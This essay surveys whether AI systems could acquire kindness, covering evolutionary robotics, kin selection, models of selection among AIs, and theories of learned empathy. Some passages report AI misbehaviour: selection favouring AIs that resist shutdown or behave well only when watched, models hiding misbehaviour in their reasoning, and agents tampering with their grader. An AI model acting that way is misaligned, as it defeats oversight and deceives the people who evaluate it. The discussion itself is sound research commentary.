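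The researchers set the relatedness (*r*) within each group by cloning. In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, for example, 21 of the 28 possible pairs are identical, so *r* is 21/28, or 0.75. They tried five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times. Hamilton's rule predicts altruism when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. When *r* was greater, the robots came to share most of their food, and when it was smaller they shared very little. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near a half on average, but some populations drifted well above this and others well below, as one would expect if selection favoured neither behaviour.

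*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes another experiment with the same kind of robot, in which some items were too heavy for one robot to push. Unrelated robots evolved to collect the light items for themselves, while related robots evolved to work together to push the heavy ones, even though this lowered their own scores.

These robots are altruists in the biological sense, but nothing in them could count as empathy. They couldn't remember past encounters or tell one robot from another, and their sharing depended on a single output neuron. The condition that helps to explain a sister's love for her brother produced only a simple mechanism in the robots that controlled whether they shared.

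However, the researchers had supplied the switch. The network was too small for empathy, even if empathy would have been useful, so the experiment can't show what selection would do with a more complex mind. It does show that satisfying Hamilton's rule doesn't guarantee any particular feeling or motive.

### The right payoffs and no reciprocity

Even helping behaviour may fail to evolve. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots that foraged in pairs. Occasionally a robot got stuck and changed colour. It would eventually break free, but did so five times faster if its partner came close and stayed there, which left the partner less time to forage. Robots that evolved with clones as partners helped almost four times as often as they did by accident when they couldn't see their partner. Robots that evolved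 with unrelated partners helped less than a sixth as often as they would have by accident, because they avoided stuck robots.

André and Nolfi then added a neuron that recorded how often the partner had helped. The robots now had the information they needed for reciprocity, and they kept the same partner throughout a trial. In ten runs of 2,000 generations with unrelated partners, reciprocity never evolved.

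André and Nolfi found that the payoffs could sustain reciprocity once it appeared, but that it was hard to evolve from selfishness. They bred an efficient reciprocator by artificial selection, and when they added about one of these robots per generation to ordinary populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. But these reciprocators differed from a selfish robot by at least 15 mutations, and the partial versions that arose by chance did badly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they failed to eat, and others collided with them and couldn't get away. Selection can refine a clumsy trait only if the trait already brings some advantage, and a lone reciprocator, like a lone tit-for-tat player, gains none.

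Reciprocity has evolved in humans and some other animals, so there must be ways around this obstacle. André and Nolfi suggest that reciprocity could develop from a small amount of cooperation that first spread for another reason. A developer who reproduced only the payoffs of human history could still wait a very long time for reciprocity to evolve.

### Other ways to be trusted

Even if cooperation does evolve, some people who write about AI safety doubt that kindness would come with it, because other traits can provide the same benefits. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors raise more children by making it easier to form alliances and trust each other. A reputation for honesty has similar benefits, as does having a mind that others can easily read or merging completely with an ally. The last two are mostly unavailable to people, but two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's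 code or combine into one system.

Some evidence points the other way. If people who felt nothing for others had more children than everyone else, they should be the majority by now, and they aren't. People are also fairly good at spotting a partner who only pretends to care, and they prefer partners who really do. This resembles Sober's argument about parents. It is a good reason to think that caring is an advantage among humans, who have to judge each other by faces, gossip and past conduct, but a weaker reason to expect caring among agents that can check each other directly or pretend more convincingly.

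Even if selection favoured agents that adopt some of their partners' goals, that alone would not determine how many goals an agent would adopt, how strongly it would adopt them, how long it would be patient with a partner who let it down, or which kinds of cheating it would notice. In humans, these details depend on how our ancestors lived and what sort of brain they had. For example, children identify their siblings by who was in the house and whom their mother nursed, while AI agents might identify their kin by comparing weights.

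An AI's kindness could also fail under different conditions from human kindness. Power often makes people less kind, and because this is familiar, societies have ways of guarding against it. An AI's kindness might fail in circumstances nobody had thought to watch for. An AI with a different architecture might also respond differently to the same pressures, or reason its way out of whatever kindness it had acquired.

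Nobody has measured whether small changes to these details would turn kindness into something else, so we don't know how much the details matter. Rodents comfort companions in distress, as people do, but this isn't independent evidence that kindness arises easily, because mice, voles and people inherited much of their machinery for parental care from common ancestors. These doubts are a good reason not to rely on evolution to produce kindness, but they don't show that it would fail.

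Deliberately evolving kind agents in a simulated world where they had to cooperate would also face practical problems. It would be much slower than writing a reward function directly. Programmers also know what is in a reward function they wrote, but they might struggle even to find the goals of a mind produced entirely by an evolutionary search. And if every design the search could reach led to a callous agent, running it for more generations wouldn't help.

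Selection might also produce altruism toward the wrong recipients. Agents that evolved by cooperating only with each other would have no particular reason to be kind to people.

### Studying birds

The Wright brothers learned about flight by studying birds, without having to repeat the evolution of birds. The same could be true of kindness, because evolution produced a learning process that fairly reliably makes people care about each other, and researchers can study that process in living people. They wouldn't have to copy every detail, just as an aeroplane doesn't flap its wings.

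A process that makes people kind to each other may not make a powerful being kind to a weak one. Most people eat animals, and an AI much more capable than we are might treat us in a similar way. Suppose, though, that one person in a thousand could be trusted to be kind to those with no power. Singling out one person in a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and one in a million takes about twenty. That is very little information compared with what a mind contains, so the human learning process might need only modest changes to produce such kindness. However, this calculation reflects only how rare such people are. It doesn't give us a way to recognize them, and nobody has ever held as much power over others as a very capable AI might.

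### What screening off means

One could argue more generally that the history is unnecessary because the design of the human mind *screens it off*.

A fact *A* screens off a fact *B* from an outcome *C* if, once you know *A*, learning *B* doesn't change the probability of *C*. In symbols, P(*C* | *A*, *B*) = P(*C* | *A*).

For example, everyone has two copies of the gene for the ABO blood groups, one from each parent. A woman with one A copy and one O copy has blood group A, and each of her children has a one-in-two chance of getting the O copy. Once a doctor knows which copies she has, knowing her parents' blood groups can't improve this prediction, even though her copies came from them.

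The selective history of altruism can affect what people do today only through what it left behind, such as their genes, the brains those genes help build, and the societies they grow up in. An AI with a working equivalent of all of these would help in the same circumstances as a person, whatever its origins. André and Nolfi's reciprocating robot is a small example. While breeding it, they fed its memory neuron a random value and rewarded it for helping when the value was high. Its ancestors had never gained anything from being repaid, yet the finished robot reciprocated with real partners.

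The argument requires full knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose the doctor knows only that the woman's blood group is A. She might have two A copies, or one A and one O. Her parents' groups can help determine which, because if her father is group O, she must have inherited an O copy from him. When the mechanism is only partly known, its history can help fill in the rest.

Knowledge of the mechanisms behind human kindness is very incomplete. Voles can form pairs without a working oxytocin receptor, which an engineer copying pair bonding from the research of a few years ago would probably have treated as essential. Psychologists haven't settled whether empathy makes people want a victim's suffering to end for its own sake. Some of the mechanisms may lie outside the brain, if human kindness depends on having a human body and growing up slowly in a family.

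Knowing a behaviour's selective history can help fill gaps in our understanding of its mechanism. Someone who knows nothing about a bird's neurons, but knows that its feeding behaviour evolved in nests that nearly always held its own chicks, can predict that a cuckoo might fool it. An AI needs the mechanism, or something else that does the same job, but it doesn't need the selective history. An engineer who understands the mechanism poorly still has good reason to study that history.

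### Would selection among AIs favour selfishness?

Screening off concerns a mechanism as it is now. Even if developers built a caring AI, competition with other AIs could change its successors.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish AIs. AI systems vary, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others, which is all that natural selection requires. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will tend to do better. An AI that is harder to switch off will also last longer.

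Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that the mechanisms usually used to explain altruism would do little to protect people from AIs. Reciprocity would last only as long as people had something to offer. Kin selection would make AIs favour each other, because they would be far more closely related to each other than to people. In competition between groups, an all-AI group would do better than one that also had to support people, unless the people contributed something. On this account, AIs that went through the selection that produced human altruism could become kind to each other and hostile to everyone else.

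In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay based on a paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich, Boudry (2025) agrees that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but denies that this will make them selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, but they are mostly friendly because people control which ones breed. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Fierce competition between companies needn't change this, because customers want safe products. Airlines compete, for example, and flying has become much safer. A mind that blind selection didn't shape has no obvious reason to want to survive or dominate.

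The disagreement is therefore partly about who will control which AIs multiply. Boudry accepts that AIs would become dangerous if they competed in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survived and reproduced. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whether living or digital.

Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", which points to a weakness in the comparison with dogs. People would soon notice if a dog behaved well only when watched, but they might not notice a capable AI doing the same. People choosing between AIs would then have the same problem as a rater who sees only the reply.

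### A model in which helping people pays

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026). Each AI lineage in the model consists of copies with the same policy. In each cycle of training and use, a copy can be "self-directed" and put all its resources into making more copies, or it can be "aligned" and spend a fraction *c* of those resources on a service to people.

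People can reward the copies that help them, but they make mistakes. They reward an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The reward is worth *B*, measured in the same units as *c*. An aligned copy therefore gains *sB* on average and loses *c*, while a self-directed copy gains (1 − *s*)*B*. The aligned copy does at least as well if

*sB* − *c* ≥ (1 − *s*)*B*,

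which simplifies to (2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*. Lo and Zhao write *r* for 2*s* − 1, so the condition becomes

*rB* ≥ *c*.

This looks almost the same as Hamilton's rule, but here *r* measures how accurately people direct their rewards, not kinship. It ranges from 0 if they reward at random to 1 if they never make a mistake. If helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources and people are right 90% of the time, *r* is 0.8 and the reward has to be at least 0.125. If they are right only 60% of the time, *r* is 0.2 and the reward has to be at least 0.5.

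This condition also differs from Hamilton's rule in that the helper's own lineage, rather than the recipient, has more offspring. That makes it closer to the condition for reciprocity, *w* ≥ *c*/*b*, or *wb* ≥ *c*. In both cases, the helper gains overall if a large enough return is likely enough. An aligned lineage that meets the condition isn't altruistic in the biological sense, and the model doesn't show whether the lineage cares about anyone.

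Helping people can also benefit an AI lineage without everyday rewards, by acting as insurance. Copies that share weights and hardware can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the ones that have helped them. If people never make mistakes and lineages can't restore themselves, the first such failure wipes out a lineage with no aligned copies, but one with only aligned copies grows more slowly in every normal cycle.

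Growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so long-run success depends on the average logarithm of growth. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any cycle and *f* the share of copies that are aligned. Apart from terms that don't depend on *f*, the average is

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *fc*).

This is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *fc*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*, provided *p* ≤ *c*. If the chance of failure is 2% and the cost of helping is 10%, then in the most successful lineage a fifth of the copies help people and the rest look after themselves.

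The incentive is fragile. With the same numbers, selection favours no alignment at all if people correctly identify aligned copies less than about 86% of the time. Even if people never make a mistake, alignment disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. Growth in the number of AIs has a similar effect because it spreads limited human help more thinly. Lineages might also invest in restoring themselves, and alignment drops abruptly to zero once that becomes more productive than earning human help.

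People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, so each person would rather leave it to others. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, which would be very slow, since they estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. But a company could be tempted to leave the checking to others as soon as it sets its next budget.

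Punishing self-directed AIs would make alignment more attractive to them, but heavy penalties would also increase their incentive to deceive the people who impose them. Lo and Zhao cite a study in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. They also describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

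The model only works out what follows from its assumptions, and nobody knows the real values of its quantities. But it helps show where Hendrycks and Boudry disagree. If people can recognize helpful AIs and the AIs still need people, selection can favour helping people. If either condition fails, alignment that developers have established will tend to disappear when they lift their restrictions. André and Nolfi saw something similar when they started ten populations with robots they had bred to help any partner in need. When partners were unrelated and selection no longer favoured helping, the robots rapidly became less helpful.

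## Does empathy arise from general learning alone?

An AI wouldn't need the history of natural selection behind human altruism if it could acquire the underlying mechanisms another way, and the simplest would be ordinary learning. People learn to read, drive and play chess without an evolved mechanism for any of these. If they learn to empathize in the same general way, a learning AI might too, without anyone designing it to.

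### Learned matching

Many researchers think affective empathy is innate and evolved because it made parents look after their young. In *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people and other animals learn it instead.

Heyes distinguishes an automatic process from a controlled one. When someone sees a stranger wince, the automatic process starts to change the observer's own face and heartbeat in the same direction almost at once. The controlled process interprets this reaction, takes account of who the stranger is, and leads to a decision about what to do. Heyes's theory, *learned matching*, concerns only the automatic process.

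The theory relies on association, the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a sound that regularly came before food. When a baby is distressed, she cries and hears herself crying. After this has happened many times, the sound of crying brings on some of the distress by itself, even if another baby is making it. Each association links the outward sign of an emotion to the inner feeling of the same emotion. Three kinds of experience can build these links:

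- Self-stimulation, as when the baby hears her own cries. This works for sounds, and for gestures she can see herself make, such as clenching a fist. It doesn't work for facial expressions, because she can't see her own face.
- Synchronous emotion, when several people react to the same event in the same way. A football fan who feels disappointed sees other fans wincing.
- Mirroring by a carer, as when a father smiles back at a smiling baby. The baby sees a smile while feeling pleased.

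Rodents freeze or squeak when they see another animal receive an electric shock, but only if they have received shocks themselves. The theory predicts this, since a rat that has never felt a shock has had no chance to link its own squeaks to that pain. However, an inherited mechanism might also need some experience of shocks before it responded to them.

Rodents also respond more strongly to familiar companions. Supporters of the innate view see this as a sign that empathy evolved to benefit relatives and partners. Heyes points out that a mouse has shared the most frights with its cagemates, so learned matching predicts the same result. Learned matching can also explain why dogs and their owners catch each other's emotions, since the same loud noises startle both and the same visitors please both.

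Human babies get enough practice. In the studies of Western families that Heyes cites, babies spent about 65% of their waking time face to face with a carer. About once a minute, one matched the other's behaviour, and in 79% of cases the carer copied the baby. Children of depressed mothers receive less mirroring and are less empathic, but they also share their mothers' genes, so this comparison alone can't show that less mirroring causes lower empathy.

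### Objections to learned matching

One objection is that empathy appears too early for babies to have learned it. In their first three days, newborns cry more at the sound of another newborn crying than at white noise, computer-made crying or the cries of an infant chimpanzee. Heyes replies that a newborn has already spent hours hearing its own cries. Newborns also respond more to other newborns than to older babies, whose cries sound less like their own. There is no obvious reason why an innate response to others' distress would differ in this way.

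One study found that newborns cried most at recordings of their own crying, but another found that they cried less at their own cries than at other babies'. Heyes suggests that the babies in the second study had grown used to their own cries, which they had produced only 30 seconds before the test. That may be right, but the findings about babies' own cries are too inconsistent to settle much.

A second objection comes from twin studies, which show that genetic differences partly explain why some people are more empathic than others. Heyes accepts this but says the tests don't isolate matching. Genes might instead affect how much a child cares about company, how well it identifies emotions or how well it controls its own. This is a fair answer, but genes could still affect matching too.

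The most striking evidence for the learning theory is that experience can reverse empathic matching in adults. Englis and colleagues had people watch someone in distress. The viewers' empathic responses grew stronger if they had an unpleasant experience at the same time, and weaker if they had a pleasant one. After only 16 mismatched trials, in which distress was paired with a pleasant experience, the viewers' bodily reactions and facial expressions suggested indifference or even envy and sadism. Heyes has found no evidence that evolution prepared people to learn matching links more easily than mismatched ones.

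Robots can be used to test whether association is enough. In one project, a human carer imitated the facial expressions of a robot baby, which linked each expression it saw to its own current internal state. The robot later responded to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and states. Association can therefore produce matching responses, but the designers had already given the robot its internal states and expressions.

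Human babies also start with more than a capacity to learn. Their bodies make them feel pain and cry when they are distressed, and they grow up among people whose bodies work the same way and who copy their facial expressions. So even if Heyes is right that humans inherit no mechanism for matching their feelings to other people's, general learning produces this matching only by building on inherited feelings, which a network lacks at the start of pretraining.

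### When another person's happiness pays

Learning can also affect whether people want someone else to do well. Yi Zhang, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, led four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, published in *Psychological Science* as *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*.

In *How the Brain Learns to Care*, the university's account of the research, Wachtel describes participants watching a cartoon character go through ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether the participant had gained or lost something. Some participants gained when the character was happy, and others gained when it was unhappy.

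Participants then saw new scenes with the same character and no rewards. Those who had gained from its happiness reported more empathy for it. They also worked harder for rewards while looking at its positive emotions, which suggests that its happiness had become motivating.

In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Sometimes they lost points if they chose the card it preferred. Wachtel reports that people who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

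Participants thus gave up some of their own reward for a character whose happiness no longer brought them any. But they were adults who presumably cared about other people already, so the experiments show that learning can redirect concern but leave open whether it can create concern in someone who has none. The comparison group had profited from the character's misfortune, so part of the difference may come from a loss of empathy in that group. The experiments also included only a few unrewarded scenes, which don't show that the effect would survive months without reward. It might fade, just as a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell eventually stops if the food never comes.

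### Would a selfish learner become empathic by default?

Some AI researchers think that empathy can develop without a mirroring parent or a reward for other people's happiness. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that it arises by default in any learner with a certain design, which mammals have and future AI systems may have.

The learner has a *world model*, which represents situations and predicts what will happen next, and a few simple sources of reward, such as food and pain. It can't experience every situation to find out how rewarding each one is, so it also learns a *reward model*, which predicts reward from the world model's representation of a situation.

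An efficient world model will reuse concepts across the learner and other people, so its representations of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" will overlap. The reward model has learned from experience that the learner's own pain is bad. Because the two representations are so similar, it predicts that her pain will be bad too, which makes the learner averse to her pain even though its rewards are entirely selfish.

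Millidge notes that this would explain why people empathize most with those who are most like them, and why so many animals show some empathy. But learned matching also predicts both facts, so they don't show which account is right. Millidge also suggests that an AI trained largely on human text might represent human experiences much as it represents its own, which would give it some concern for people.

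Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the mistake wouldn't last. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, since both are white foods eaten with a fork, but one bite is enough to correct that expectation. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also similar, but no adult confuses them, since only eating it fills the stomach.

To illustrate the correction with made-up numbers, suppose the reward model uses two facts about a painful event: that somebody is in pain, and that the learner is the one in pain. Each fact has a weight, and the model predicts the reward by adding the weights of the facts that are true. The actual reward is −10 when the learner is in pain and 0 when anyone else is.

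At first the learner has experienced only its own pain. "I am in pain" and "somebody is in pain" were both true every time, so it has learned equal weights of −5 for them, which add up to the correct reward prediction of −10. When it first sees a woman in pain, only "somebody is in pain" is true, so it predicts −5, which is the empathy that Millidge describes.

The actual reward is 0, so the prediction was too low by 5. If the learner corrects each relevant weight by a fifth of the error, the weight for "somebody is in pain" rises from −5 to −4. The next time the learner itself is in pain, it predicts −4 + −5 = −9 and gets −10. The error is now −1, so both weights fall by 0.2, to −4.2 and −5.2.

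If the two kinds of event keep alternating, the predicted reward when the woman is in pain changes as follows:

| Times the learner has experienced each kind of event since first seeing her in pain | Predicted reward when she is in pain |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5 |
| 1 | −4.2 |
| 10 | −1.7 |
| 30 | −0.3 |

The reward predicted from the woman's pain approaches zero, and the weight for "it is me" approaches −10. The learner then predicts its own rewards accurately and is indifferent to her pain. A learner that couldn't tell whose pain it was would have a single weight of around −5, and it would remain empathic because it predicted its own rewards poorly.

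### Why doesn't human empathy disappear?

Most adults do feel for others, so something must prevent this correction or make up for it. In a comment on Millidge's essay, Byrnes favors the explanation that the brain can detect when a feeling comes from imagining someone else's situation, and then withholds the error signal. In the example, the weight for "somebody is in pain" would stay at −5. But the brain would need a special mechanism to do this, so empathy would not come from general learning alone.

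Millidge answered that people often do lose empathy with experience. Doctors may be an example. Heyes cites evidence that medical training reduces empathy, and that doctors' brains respond less than other people's within about a tenth of a second of seeing pain. Byrnes suspects that people who repeatedly see suffering mostly learn to turn their attention away from it. Millidge also agreed that the default effect would probably disappear under strong optimization, but thought developers could still build on it if they trained the AI in a way that strengthened it.

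Learning might also preserve empathy if other people's suffering often led to a loss for the learner. Suppose half the time the woman is in pain, the learner loses 4 because she can't help the learner that day. The correct prediction is then −2 rather than 0, and further learning would keep it there. The participants in Zhang's experiments were in a similar position, since the character's happiness predicted their own gains.

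In the discussion below *Against empathy-by-default*, one commenter argued that being nice to people often benefits us, because they are usually nice in return. Byrnes objected that someone who is kind only for this reason will stop when the situation changes. Similarly, children learn not to drive because it is illegal and dangerous for them, but they start driving without hesitation once they are old enough.

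Matthew Barnett, another commenter, replied that people turn some useful habits into moral principles. They learn that violence and theft rarely benefit them, come to see them as wrong, and then refrain even when they could get away with them. Byrnes thinks this requires an innate drive to follow norms and win the approval of people one admires, since people don't moralize every useful habit. Wearing shoes that fit is nearly always a good idea, for example, but nobody thinks it immoral to wear a tight pair. Barnett agreed that people are selective and suggested that they moralize some habits partly because others teach them to.

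The shoe example is a good reply to the idea that any useful habit becomes a principle, though it doesn't show what makes moral habits different. But if Byrnes is right about the innate drive, an AI could learn all our norms without acquiring our attachment to them.

### Modelling other people

The correction in the example starts from an overlap between the learner's model of itself and its model of others. An AI may start with little of this overlap. Nate Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that human empathy may depend on a quirk of our brains. People are so alike that the machinery a person uses to understand herself also works for understanding others. If the brain uses it for both, imagining someone else's pain can easily trigger something like pain.

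Soares suggests that an AI might have nothing that corresponds closely to human emotions, and that several separate parts of it might serve the functions that pain serves in humans. There would then be less reason for it to represent people the way it represents itself. Soares offers this as one example of how an AI's different architecture could matter, not as proof that AIs will lack empathy.

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala is more optimistic. Sotala points out that people constantly have to predict what others want. Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end. Sotala proposes that caring about someone uses the same simulation of what they want, but the thought of them getting it also becomes rewarding in itself. For example, Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls but is pleased when a friend who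 collects them finds a new one.

On this hypothesis, the complicated part of kindness is understanding what people want, and an AI has to learn much of this anyway to follow instructions well. Evolution's more intricate contribution was rules for when to feel kindly and when to feel envy or fear, and an AI could do without the envy and fear. Sotala agrees with Soares that people rely on similarities between their minds when they simulate each other, but language models predict people fairly well with a very different design. Some autistic people likewise become good at understanding others by explicitly working out what motivates them.

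This is a good reason to think that understanding people doesn't require a human-like mind. But nothing in the task of predicting people makes their satisfaction rewarding to the learner. A con artist, for example, also needs to know what his victims want. Millidge likewise expects any powerful world model to learn how other minds work, whether or not the learner cares about them.

Simple simulations support it too. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man gave one of two agents a supply of food, which it could eat or pass to its hungry partner. The agent rarely passed food when it could only observe its partner's hunger, but often did once the researchers made that hunger count as part of the agent's own need. Sanyal found the same in a different kind of agent in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026). The missing piece may therefore be small,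 as Sotala thinks, but the agents in these experiments didn't acquire it by learning about their partners.

### Mirror neurons in a small network

*Mirror neurons*, which researchers first identified in macaque monkeys, fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Millidge thinks any good world model will develop something similar, because it is efficient to represent an action the same way whoever performs it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for such units in small artificial networks and suggested that they could be a basis for empathy in AI.

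The networks learned a simple game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross a landscape. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character with none left gets stuck. Frog can hop forward, jump for a fly to regain energy, leap over rough ground, or give up one unit of energy so that Toad gains two. The scene moves on only if both characters move forward, so rescuing Toad also benefits Frog.

Wyrick generated about six million game positions from random play and wrote a function that labelled each with roughly the best move for Frog. The networks learned to predict these labels. They were tiny, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 artificial neurons each. Wyrick trained them with 50 combinations of settings and saved more than 3,500 snapshots during training.

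Wyrick measured mirroring by comparing each neuron's average activity when neither character was in distress with its average activity when only Frog was and when only Toad was. The neuron's score was the smaller of the two increases, so a neuron that responded to only one character scored close to zero or below. In one network, a neuron's activity rose from 0.003 to 0.039 when Toad was in distress and rose more when Frog was, so its score was the Toad increase, about 0.037 (calculated before rounding). Wyrick averaged the scores of all the neurons to get an index for the whole network.

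Four of the 17 neurons in that network's first hidden layer clearly responded to both characters' distress. Wyrick then traced their strongest connections through the second layer to the moves:

- All four fed a neuron that strongly favoured leaping, which gets Frog itself past rough ground.
- One neuron that favoured helping got no positive input from any of the four. It relied on two neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress.
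- Another neuron that favoured helping combined three of the four with the same two Toad-specific neurons, one of which supplied its strongest input.

Wyrick describes the last of these circuits as a functional counterpart of affective empathy, because it handles Toad's distress partly through the neurons that respond to Frog's. But a neuron that responds to both characters may just represent that someone is stuck. That information helps in choosing almost any move, and a program trained to exploit a stuck opponent would need it too. In this network, the shared signal mainly made Frog look after itself.

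The network also had no rewards or needs of its own, so Frog's distress wasn't bad for it the way an agent's own hunger can be. It helped Toad because its training labels marked helping as the correct action in positions like that one. If Wyrick had labelled those positions "leap", the same training would have taught the network to leave Toad behind, and it might still have had neurons that responded to both characters.

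The mirroring index rose early in training, then fell steadily while the network kept improving at the game. The decline resembles the correction in the worked example, but Byrnes's argument doesn't require it. Byrnes expects thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others to keep some overlap, because both involve the same concepts. He predicts only that a selfish learner will stop treating other people's pain as its own.

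## Could the machinery be designed and built in?

If general learning produces an AI that understands people but doesn't care how they feel, its designers would have to build in the caring, and they would need to know how. Byrnes, who argues that empathy doesn't arise by default, has spent years trying to figure out how human empathy works in enough detail for a programmer to write something similar.

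He has in mind what he calls brain-like AGI, which would learn continually by reinforcement, as he thinks the brain does. Its code would have a slot where programmers could put any reward function they liked. In people, the inborn circuits of the steering subsystem provide the reward function.

### How an inborn circuit could detect a feeling

Suppose Anna hears that her friend Zoe is miserable, and feels bad for her. Anna's idea of Zoe's misery is learned, so an inborn circuit has no obvious way to respond to it, which is the difficulty Turner described. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and proposes a solution with four ingredients in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

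The process starts with crude inborn detectors. One brainstem circuit reacts to small things that skitter, which is useful because some spiders are venomous, but it also reacts to harmless centipedes and misses a venomous spider that is sitting still. Other detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and Byrnes proposes that these all switch on a single signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

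The detectors work only when there is someone to see or hear. Short-term predictors extend their reach by learning to trigger inborn reactions themselves, as the Thought Assessors do in Byrnes's account of laughter. This is why a man shivers when he is told there is a spider behind him. In the same way, the "thinking of a conspecific" signal can turn on when Anna merely thinks about Zoe.

Predictors could easily learn the wrong thing. If Anna is daydreaming about a beach when a spider runs across the wall, a predictor might learn to associate beaches with fear. Byrnes's third ingredient is control over attention and the rate of learning. The inborn circuit draws Anna's attention to the spider, so she stops thinking about the beach before the predictor learns anything. The brain can also turn learning off, so that while Anna is only imagining a spider, the predictor still makes predictions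 but doesn't update them.

The last ingredient combines the other three to detect another person's feelings. Anna has a concept of stress, which she learned partly from her own body, and one of her predictors has learned that her body is usually stressed when this concept is active. When Zoe walks in, the "thinking of a conspecific" signal comes on and, for a fraction of a second, cuts off Anna's attention to her own body. Anna's concepts of bodily feelings can then respond to Zoe, whom she is attending to. If Zoe looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active, and the predictor sends a stress signal to the steering subsystem. Because the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is on at the same moment, the steering subsystem can treat the stress as Zoe's.

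A different predictor tracks how Zoe affects Anna. If Zoe were a tyrannical boss, it would learn to predict stress for Anna whenever Zoe appeared, even when Zoe was in an excellent mood. The steering subsystem can therefore receive both Anna's own reaction to Zoe and her impression of how Zoe feels.

This arrangement would explain why empathy doesn't fade with experience. The selfish learner in the earlier worked example gradually stopped minding the woman's pain because it adjusted its prediction each time her pain did it no harm. In Byrnes's model, the predictor that reads feelings learns only while Anna is attending to her own body, so seeing Zoe in pain never teaches it that pain is harmless.

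The model also limits what social instincts can respond to. Anna can imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but her steering subsystem can't use that thought because it has no representation of saxophones. It can only use the kinds of signal it already handles, such as pain, pleasure and bodily arousal. The response Byrnes describes is also much briefer than what people usually call empathy. Anna doesn't have to take Zoe's perspective or dwell on her situation, because a learned link between Zoe and a feeling is enough.

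### Four rewards from one circuit

Knowing that Zoe is unhappy doesn't yet make Anna want to help. Byrnes proposes a further circuit, the "compassion / spite circuit", that turns this information into a reward or a punishment. The result also depends on where Anna places Zoe on a scale from enemy to friend, and on how much Anna's body is aroused when she notices Zoe, which roughly tracks how much is at stake for Anna.

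Leaving out some complications, the reward is a product of three numbers:

reward = *F* × *A* × *P*,

where *F* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *A* is the arousal, and *P* is how pleased the other person seems to be, with negative values for displeasure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Anna's boss and her neighbour both count as mild friends (*F* = 0.5) and both look unhappy (*P* = −2). If her arousal is 4 for the boss and 1 for the neighbour, she gets −4 from the boss's unhappiness and −1 from the neighbour's. If a rival with *F* = −0.5 and *A* = 1 looks equally unhappy, she gets +1, so the rival's misery is pleasant.

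Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four streams, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about Anna at the time:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: Anna wants her friends to be happy | *Approval Reward*: Anna wants her friends to like and admire her |
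| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: Anna wants her enemies to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: Anna wants to pick fights with her enemies |

The right-hand column needs no extra machinery. When Zoe looks Anna in the eye, Anna's detectors respond strongly, so the circuit is most active when Zoe is thinking about her. Much of the reward Anna gets from Zoe's good moods therefore comes when Zoe is pleased with *her*, and she learns to want that in particular. Someone whose circuit responded only to strong signals like eye contact would learn mostly to want admiration. If the circuit also responded to weaker signals, like a voice across the room, compassion would have more chance to develop.

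Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains much of why people follow norms, so it is a candidate for the innate drive he thought was missing from Barnett's account of moral habits. It works in private too, because people can imagine how someone they admire would react, even if that person is far away or fictional. Over time the imagined approval becomes part of a person's self-image, and someone who is proud of being honest may tell the truth even when a lie would be safe.

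Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors and feels "pretty good" about the ideas on attention and reading feelings, but he calls the particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would sort friends from enemies. He guesses that the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is in the medial preoptic area, where Kohl and colleagues studied parental care in mice. Researchers could look for the signal by finding a face detector in the brainstem, tracing where its output goes, and examining each target.

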